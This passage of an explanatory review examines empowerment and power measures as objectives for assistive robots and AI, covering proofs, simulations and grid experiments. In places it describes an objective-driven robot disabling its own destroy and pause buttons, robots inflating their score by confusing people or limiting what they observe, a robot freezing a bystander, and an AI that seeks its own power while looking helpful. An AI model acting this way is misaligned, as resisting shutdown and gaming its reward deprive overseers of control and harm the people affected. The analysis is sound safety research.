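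Now suppose someone swaps the wires, and the person keeps pressing the button that matches the end they want. The trolley goes to the wrong end 90 percent of the time. An observer who knows about the swap can still work out what the person wanted, so goal revelation remains 0.9 bits. Empowerment is also unchanged. Attainment falls from 0.9 to 0, and the floor also falls to 0.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove the general result that exchanging which goal leads to which outcome leaves revelation the same, so no formula based on revelation alone can guarantee attainment. They note that Reddy, Levine and Dragan had encountered a version of this problem in a method for learning control interfaces, where shuffling the keys did not change how much information commands carried about next states. Reddy and colleagues added a reward for commands that fit the situation consistently, because they assumed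 that people press keys more erratically when the layout makes no sense.

The swapped trolley behaves like the contrary robot from earlier. Attainment is zero in the proof because the proof keeps the person's behavior fixed, but it would rise once they learned to press the other button. A robot that measured attainment would detect the swap only if it correctly modeled what the person believes about the buttons.

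Researchers could also use goal revelation to monitor deployed systems. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a second floor that allows goals to overlap and needs only two numbers from records of use: how often people reach the goal they pursued, and how many of the N goals are satisfied on average. The records must therefore show which goal people were pursuing. With four goals, a 90 percent success rate and one goal satisfied on average, the floor is again 1.37 bits. But if the person never reaches the goal they pursued and always reaches one of the others, the floor is still 0.42 bits, so an operator has to check the success rate too. They recommend this floor for monitoring and not for training, because a system rewarded for its own measurement would have an incentive to distort it.

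### A simulation of 50,000 states

The toggle board and the swapped wires are extreme cases. To compare the quantities in ordinary cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a simulated person had eight actions, each with random probabilities of leading to five outcomes. Each outcome was a possible goal, and the person always chose the action most likely to achieve the current goal.

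The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as the theorem requires. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. Noise in the outcomes accounted for most of what observers could not learn about the goal. In about a third of the states, two or more goals also called for the same action, like the two recipes that begin with meat.

The table shows how similarly the scores ranked the states from best to worst. The middle column is calculated from the rank correlations in the paper.

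| Scores compared | Pairs of states ranked in the same order | Environments with the same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and revelation | about 88% | 57.8% |
| Revelation and floor | about 81% | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and floor | about 79% | not reported |

Empowerment and revelation agreed on the best state at a rate that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe as close to a coin flip. Two unrelated scores would agree only 2 percent of the time, because there were 50 states to choose from. On average, the state with the highest revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment. In these environments, a robot that maximized empowerment would usually find a state that was good for revelation, but often not the best one.

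The simulation's setup makes agreement more likely, as the paper points out. Every outcome was a goal, so there was nothing like the switches, and the person always knew which outcome each action led to. Agreement fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew.

### Power as the ability to attain goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed the measure of individual power in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* to replace empowerment in a robot's objective. Their later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives most of the formula from axioms, or requirements that any reasonable measure should meet.

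Goal attainment is 1 if the current state already satisfies the goal. Otherwise it is the expected attainment at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor. The axioms for attainment leave several formulas possible, and the paper chooses this one because it is the simplest. The axioms for combining goals are more restrictive:

| Requirement | What it implies |
|---|---|
| The names of the goals don't matter, unreachable goals add nothing, and a goal that is equally attainable in two states doesn't affect which state ranks higher. | Power depends on a sum with one term per goal. |
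| Moving attainment from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. | Each term grows faster and faster as attainment rises. |
| Reducing all attainment values by the same factor doesn't change the ranking of states. | Each term is C^ζ, with ζ above 1. |
| The powers a person has in two unrelated situations add up. | Power is the logarithm of the sum. |

The paper suggests setting ζ to 2. With this value, the trolley robots score as follows if the two ends of the track are the only goals:

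| Robot and person | Attainment of left, right | Empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the press exactly | 1, 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Follows the press with 10 percent error | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.53 bits | 0.70 bits |
| Always drives left | 1, 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Picks an end at random | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 bits | −1 bit |
| Does the opposite, and the person knows | 1, 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
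| Does the opposite, and the person doesn't know | 0, 0 | 1 bit | minus infinity |

Individual power separates the last two cases, but it also ranks a robot that always drives left above one that picks an end at random. That ranking comes from the second axiom and is open to dispute. If people want each end equally often, both robots succeed half the time, and someone who wants the right-hand end would prefer the random one.

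### How a robot that maximizes power would behave

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* works out what such a robot would do in small models. In one, the robot decides how many options to offer a person who chooses well but not perfectly. More options mean more attainable goals but also more mistakes. The best number is (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), or about 19 when β is 3 and ζ is 2. The person has 2.4 bits of power with 19 options but only 1.5 with 100. Over the same range, their empowerment rises from 4.2 to 6.6 bits, because it does not account for mistakes.

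In another model, a person gives the wrong command 10 percent of the time, and the robot can ask for confirmation before acting. If each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 percent, acting on the first command gives an attainment of 0.89. Asking once raises it to 0.96, but asking a second time lowers it slightly, so the robot asks once.

An objective meant to protect people's power can give a robot a reason to disable its own off switches. In a model where the robot can disable a pause button and a destroy button, it usually disables the destroy button, because a person who destroyed it would permanently lose its help. It leaves the pause button on unless it expects the person to use it often or considers its own help very valuable. In one numerical example, it keeps the pause button only if it expects the person to press it in fewer than about one step in eleven.

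Heitzig and Potham also trained a robot on a small grid, where a locked door stood between a simulated person and their goal. The robot's reward treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without ever estimating which cell the person wanted. This shows that a robot trained on the measure can learn to help, but not that the measure is better than empowerment. A reward for the number of cells the person can reach would favor the same steps when every cell counts as a goal, and the experiment didn't include a robot trained with that reward.

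Both papers recommend that the robot favor actions with higher scores without always taking the highest, in case the measure leaves out something important. They also call for independent attempts to find its failures.

### The human model and the list of goals

To calculate attainment, the robot needs a model of what the person would do in pursuit of each goal, including goals they have never pursued. Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce models that are convenient but inaccurate.

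The robot also needs a list of possible goals, and how a designer divides goals into entries affects the result. If the list has one entry for going outside and a hundred for different dinners, a robot can score well by keeping the dinners available while locking the person indoors. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acknowledges that the list can be badly specified or manipulated. It considers, as one remedy, treating every possible state as a goal so that nobody has to write a list.

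That remedy would bring back the problem with the toggle board. If every final state is a goal, the robot that blocks the rooms lets the person attain 64 goals, one for each pattern of switches, and the robot that opens the rooms lets them attain five. The person's individual power is then 6 bits with the first robot and 2.32 bits with the second, the same as their empowerment when only final states count. The open rooms score higher only if someone has already decided that the rooms matter and the switches do not.

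Individual power also does not depend on which goal the person actually has. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family whose holiday options shrink when they have a child, and warns that a robot protecting their options should not discourage them from having one. A robot that maximizes individual power could do so, because individual power adds up everything the family might want, and the lost holidays reduce the total.

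### Whether a wide range of goals makes influence a fair proxy

The toggle board counts against empowerment only because nobody wants a particular pattern of switches. A defender of empowerment can reply that designers rarely know what people will want, and that people change their minds. If almost any outcome might matter to someone, a robot that keeps many outcomes achievable will also keep many goals achievable.

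Some of the mathematics supports this reply. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proves that individual power is at least as large as empowerment in a one-step choice, if every outcome is a goal, the person is perfectly rational and ζ is 1. Let Z be the sum, over all outcomes, of the highest probability that any action gives each outcome. Dividing each of these probabilities by Z gives a reference distribution. No action makes any outcome more than Z times as likely as this distribution does, so the person's choice of action can carry at most log₂ Z bits of information about the outcome. Their empowerment is therefore at most log₂ Z, which is their individual power.

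The average attainment over N outcomes is therefore at least 2^Emp / N. At the sticking door, for example, empowerment is 0.32 bits, so average attainment is at least 0.62. The true average is 0.75, because the person can always stay and can get through half the time. Unlike the guarantee in Theorem 3.1, this bound holds for a perfectly rational person.

Both results require goals to be spread evenly over outcomes. Giving every outcome some chance of mattering is not enough. Suppose a person in the hall might want any of the four rooms or any of the 64 patterns of switches. If all 68 goals are equally likely, blocking the rooms is the better policy, since it satisfies 94 percent of the goals, compared with 7 percent for opening them. If there is a 99 percent chance that the person wants one of the rooms, blocking them satisfies the person's goal only 1 percent of the time, even though empowerment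 is the same in both cases.

People's goals are probably closer to the second case. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe that we care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. A detailed description of the world contains far more such particles than goals, so the defense is strongest when a designer has already limited the state to things people care about, as on the grid with heavy blocks.

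For other distributions of goals, the appendix to *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* says that its argument needs a correction term that favors the states people are more likely to want. The robot would then have to know or estimate which states those are, which is part of what ESR was designed to avoid.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests, but does not test, a compromise in which the robot weights each goal by its current probability and revises the weights as it learns about the person. With equal weights, the robot would protect every goal alike. As the weights concentrated on one goal, it would behave more like the robot in an ordinary assistance game. If all the weight were on the left end of the track, a robot that always drove the trolley left would score as well as one that followed the buttons. The person's influence would therefore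 depend on how quickly the robot learns and forgets.

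## Commitments, bystanders and the choice of whom to empower

Suppose a designer has limited the state to things people care about, so that a person with more influence over it usually gets more of what they want. A robot that maximizes that person's influence can still obstruct them when they want to settle on one thing, and it can take options away from everyone else nearby.

### Goals that close options

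*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family whose holiday options shrink when they have a child. The size of the loss depends on how far ahead the robot looks. Suppose the family can choose among eight destinations each year without a child, but if they have one, they can choose between only two for the next 18 years and then among eight again. If the state records only the destination, their empowerment is 3 bits a year without a child and 1 bit a year during those 18 years.

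A robot that looks one year ahead counts the child as a loss of 2 bits. If it looks further ahead, it counts a loss of 17 bits when it values each year 10 percent less than the one before, and 36 bits when it doesn't discount. A longer horizon therefore gives the robot more reason to discourage the family, because the family never gets extra holidays later to make up for the ones it lost.

Looking further ahead does help when a commitment later opens more options than it closed. Suppose a medical student has 1 bit of influence a year for five years and 4 bits a year after that, while someone who never enrolls has 3 bits every year. A robot that values each year 10 percent less than the last would discourage enrolling. At 5 percent it would encourage enrolling, and at about 8 percent the two choices are equally good.

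A different definition of the state could reverse the result for the family. If the state also describes the child's life, the parents' actions influence much more of the state, and the same robot might press a reluctant couple to have children. Neither calculation includes what the couple wants.

A designer can take the family's wishes into account again by combining empowerment with goal inference. Suppose the robot assigns probability b to the family wanting a child, value V to helping them if they do, and weight c to each bit of empowerment lost. With the loss of 17 bits, the robot helps if bV is greater than 17c. If V is 34 and c is 1, it has to be more than 50 percent sure that they want a child. For a commitment of the same value that reduces empowerment by only 2 bits, 6 percent is enough. This caution is sensible because a robot should have better evidence before it helps someone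 do something they can't easily undo. But the designer has to choose c, and the robot again needs a model of what people want.

If c is too high, the robot may block even small commitments, much as the Lunar Lander copilot hovered instead of landing. Heitzig and Potham's power measure does not solve the family's problem either, because it also counts the lost holidays.

### Cannell's case for empowerment

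In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell (2022) argues that a safe AI would only need to empower people and would not need a detailed model of their values. His argument starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals want many of the same means, such as money, knowledge and survival. An AI that secured these means for people would serve their long-term goals without knowing what those goals were.

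Cannell also expects any advanced AI to be able to estimate its own future influence and to model other people, so it could estimate their influence in the same way. He warns that people's values will change, so an AI that locked in a mistaken model of those values could do great harm.

In a reply to a commenter, Cannell states the claim as a limit. Let V be the value of a world state to a person, P the person's power in that state, and β the discount factor. He says that for a wide class of values V, the plan that maximizes Σₜ βᵗP approaches the plan that maximizes Σₜ βᵗV as β approaches 1.

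The claim fails if people want to make permanent choices. Suppose a person stands in a hall with four rooms, each of which locks behind them for good. They want to be in one particular room and gain 1 point for every step they spend there. The plan with the highest value is to enter that room at once, whatever β is. The plan with the most power is to stay in the hall forever, where at each step they could enter any of the four rooms or stay put, which gives them 2.32 bits. Raising β only makes the difference larger.

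Charlie Steiner and another reader similarly object, in the comments on the essay, that an AI with this objective would prefer that people accumulate resources but never spend them, and would prefer people who wanted the same. A third reader gives examples of people who give up options on purpose, such as tourists on a deep-sea submarine trip and environmentalists whose protest involves being tied to a tree.

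Cannell agrees that a long horizon favors saving over spending. He suggests giving the AI a discount rate like people's own, or using a learned model of human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. A short-term model would cover the submarine trip, which is over in hours, but not having a child, which is one of the longest-term human goals. Cannell acknowledges that sex is the main area where human values depart from empowerment, and that an AI that empowers only a few specific people might try to end reproduction. He expects the values that depart most from empowerment to be the most likely to change as people become "posthuman", but that would not help someone who wants a child now.

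The AI might also change what people want. One reader compares an AI that spends Monday earning money for a person with one that spends Monday brainwashing the person to be more power-hungry, so that they earn more from Tuesday on. Both raise the person's future influence. Cannell replies that an AI more capable than people would find it easier to earn the money itself. Even if that prediction is right, the objective does not count brainwashing as worse. The reply also doesn't cover a person whose influence will fall because they want to spend what they have, since earning more money for them would leave that wish in place and changing what they want would remove it.

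Cannell's argument works best while people are still building up health, money and knowledge, because many goals require them. It stops working when someone wants to use them up. When a reader asks about a person who decides to die after living 500 years, Cannell answers that an AI whose only objective was to empower people would never want them to give up. He adds that what the AI wants might no longer matter if it had already made the person powerful enough. That reply depends on the AI handing over control before the two disagree.

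### Raising the score without helping

Another problem with ESR is that it estimates effective empowerment, which cannot exceed the entropy of the person's action. A robot can raise this limit by making the person less predictable.

Suppose a kitchen has four cupboards and a cook who always needs salt. If the cupboards have labels, the cook opens the right one, and their effective empowerment is zero. If the robot removes the labels and shuffles the contents, the cook opens cupboards at random until they find the salt. Their first choice has an entropy of 2 bits. If they need a second, it has 1.58 bits, and a third has 1 bit. If the state records which cupboards are open and the robot looks one step ahead, the robot earns about 3.7 bits of reward per search on average. It earns this by wasting the cook's time, and the cook's empowerment has not changed, because they could have opened any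 cupboard in either case.

This incentive can disappear if the cook doesn't always want the same ingredient. Suppose each of four ingredients is equally likely, and the cook looks for the next one as soon as they find the previous one. With labels, every opening has an entropy of 2 bits, because an observer can't predict which ingredient the cook wants. Without labels, a search takes 2.5 openings on average, and the robot earns only about 1.5 bits per opening, so it does better to leave the labels on.

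The formula gives the robot an incentive to confuse people, but Myers and colleagues do not report a robot that acted on it. Their simulated humans earned more reward with ESR than with a random robot, which would be unlikely if the ESR robot had mostly confused them.

Myers and colleagues warn of another way to inflate the score. ESR assumes the person and the robot share the same state. If the robot can restrict what it observes, it might earn reward without helping (reward hacking). Myers and colleagues raise this as a possibility, not as something that happened in their experiments.

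Suppose that half of all days start with a dark sky, and that it rains on exactly those days. A person takes an umbrella whenever the sky is dark. A robot that sees the sky can already predict the rain, so the umbrella adds no information, and the person's effective empowerment over the weather is zero. If the robot turns its camera away from the sky, the umbrella predicts the rain perfectly, and the estimate rises to 1 bit even though the person still has no influence over the rain.

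### When helping one person costs another

The calculations so far leave out other people who share the space. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, by Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, adds one such person, a bystander whom the robot does not serve. In one example, an AI scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. The manager's colleagues then find it harder to arrange their own work, although nobody intended to harm them.

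Let J_B(πᴿ) be the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over time with discounting, when the robot follows policy πᴿ. The paper defines the bystander's loss by comparing this policy with a reference policy:

D = J_B(reference) − J_B(πᴿ)

The robot disempowers the bystander if D is positive. The user (the person the robot serves) and the bystander follow the same policies in both cases, so any difference comes from the robot. Yang and colleagues argue that this measure detects harm that checking which states remain reachable would miss. A bystander might still end up in all the same places, but only because someone else takes them there, like the person a robot carries down a corridor.

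Theorem 4.3 gives a condition for D to be positive. It concerns robot actions that increase the user's future empowerment by at least δ_U, compared with the reference, and reduce the bystander's by at least δ_B. Let η be how much more often the trained robot takes such actions than the reference does, added up over time with discounting. Let ε be the most that the bystander gains from everything else the robot does. The theorem states that

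if η · δ_B > ε, then D > 0

The bystander's loss may depend on how often the robot reduces one person's influence to increase another's, and not only on whether the environment makes this possible.

The proof has a gap, however. It treats each of these actions as causing a separate loss of δ_B. But δ_B already covers the bystander's whole future, so the proof counts a lasting loss again at every step.

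Suppose a bystander stands behind a closed door and has no influence, and the reference robot does nothing. The trained robot opens the door. If it then did nothing, the bystander would have 2 bits at every step, but while helping the user it keeps getting in the bystander's way, which leaves them with 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bystander gains 9 bits in total. Yet at every step after the door opens, their future is worth 10 bits less than if the robot stopped interfering. Adding up these losses gives η · δ_B = 90, while ε is 9, so the theorem's condition holds even though the bystander is better off.

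The appendix avoids this by letting ε cover all offsetting effects, including differences in which states the robot visits. The theorem is then true, but it amounts to little more than saying that bystanders lose influence when their losses exceed their gains.

### The grid experiments

Yang and colleagues also trained robots in 400 randomly generated layouts on a 5 × 5 grid. The user and the bystander each plan a path to a goal, earn a point for reaching it and then receive a new goal. Walls and boxes can block their way, and the robot can move the boxes. One version of the robot earned reward for the user's empowerment three steps ahead, and another for helping the user reach an inferred goal. Neither version earned reward for the bystander's empowerment.

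The robot's abilities differed between four sets of 100 layouts. The table shows how often it disempowered the bystander, compared with a robot that acted at random. Standard errors are at most 5 percentage points.

| Robot's abilities | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Has a body and can push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Has a body and can push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
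| Has no body and can move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Has no body, can move any box and can freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two objectives in the first two rows could be due to chance, but those in the last two are very unlikely to be (p < 0.01). Since the robots faced the same layouts under both objectives, the layout alone cannot explain the bystander's losses.

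The other rates are harder to interpret than the 96 percent because the definition counts any drop, however small. Noise alone could therefore produce a rate near 50 percent for a robot that was no worse for bystanders than the random one. In three of the four conditions, the empowerment-maximizing robot did not reduce the bystander's empowerment in most layouts.

Yang and colleagues hypothesize that the goal-inferring robot freezes the bystander to remove movements it treats as noise interfering with the user's inferred goal. The other robot estimates the user's empowerment by simulating a bystander who moves at random, so it already allows for these movements and gains less by stopping them.

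The experiments do not test this explanation. Also, according to an appendix, a robot trained to help the user reach a goal can observe that goal. If so, the bystander could not confuse the robot about it. A simpler explanation is that a moving bystander can get in the user's way. In the runs that Yang and colleagues examined, the robot froze the bystander when the bystander tried to move while the user was nearby, which fits both explanations.

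Bystanders also lost influence in less direct ways. A robot that could only push boxes pushed them toward the bystander's goal and then stayed on the goal. One that could also pull boxes sometimes built a narrow passage and stood in it. In another layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, and a robot that could have moved the box left it there because the user's goal never appeared in that spot. This counts as disempowerment because the reference robot, which moves boxes at random, sometimes frees the bystander. But the bystander had no less influence than if the robot had been switched off.

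More capable robots sometimes harmed bystanders less. When the empowerment-maximizing robot could move any box instead of only adjacent ones, the rate fell from 56 to 31 percent. Yang and colleagues suggest that this robot was less likely to harm the bystander because it had more ways to help the user.

The experiments estimate empowerment more crudely than the definition requires. To score a state, the program tries each possible first action for a person, has everyone, including the robot, move at random otherwise, and records where that person is after three steps. The estimate can therefore detect that a robot has put the bystander in a bad position, but not that it is ready to block whatever they do next, so it could miss a robot like the one that undoes every push of the trolley.

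The people in these experiments follow fixed rules and do not adapt to the robot, and the grid has only 25 cells. We therefore cannot use the rates to estimate how often a real assistant would harm bystanders.

### Including the bystander in the objective

A designer could reward the robot for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this in 110 other layouts, where people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. A robot that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. A robot rewarded for the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest.

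Compared with serving only the user, the joint objective significantly reduced the user's reward (p < 0.001) and increased the bystander's. In the one layout that Yang and colleagues plotted, both people still did better than with a random robot. They suggest that accepting a lower reward for the user might fit society's values better, but they leave that question open.

Adding the two values may not protect the bystander. If the user's empowerment rises from 2 bits to 5 while the bystander's falls from 2 to 0, the sum still rises from 4 to 5. A designer could give the bystander more weight, but Yang and colleagues know of no correct answer about whom to prioritize. The robot would also need to know which actions are open to each bystander, which may be unrealistic when there are many bystanders.

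### Whose empowerment

The ESR paper assumes a single human. Myers and colleagues say that the method can equally be seen as empowering a single agent made up of everyone except the robot, but this leaves out how influence is divided among those people. Suppose two people share a room with two lamps. If each controls one lamp, they can produce four outcomes together, so their combined empowerment is 2 bits. If one person controls both lamps and the other controls neither, it is still 2 bits. Adding up their separate empowerment also gives 2 bits in both cases, so a robot that maximizes either total has no reason to prefer the first arrangement. A designer who cares how influence is divided has to build that into the objective, for example by giving more weight to whoever has less.

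A designer can also choose one person to empower. Myers and colleagues note that ESR is easy to adapt for this, and ask practitioners to take care because power has historically been distributed unfairly. They also point out that reversing the sign of the reward produces a robot that minimizes a person's influence, which someone could use to handicap political opponents. Guckelsberger and colleagues have used the same reversal to create opponents in a game.

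It may be hard to tell from a system's behavior whom it serves. Cannell argues that an AI seeking power for itself and one seeking to empower people can estimate influence in the same way, differing only in whose influence they estimate. Both would benefit at first from gaining knowledge and resources, so he concludes that people could not tell them apart by their words and actions alone.
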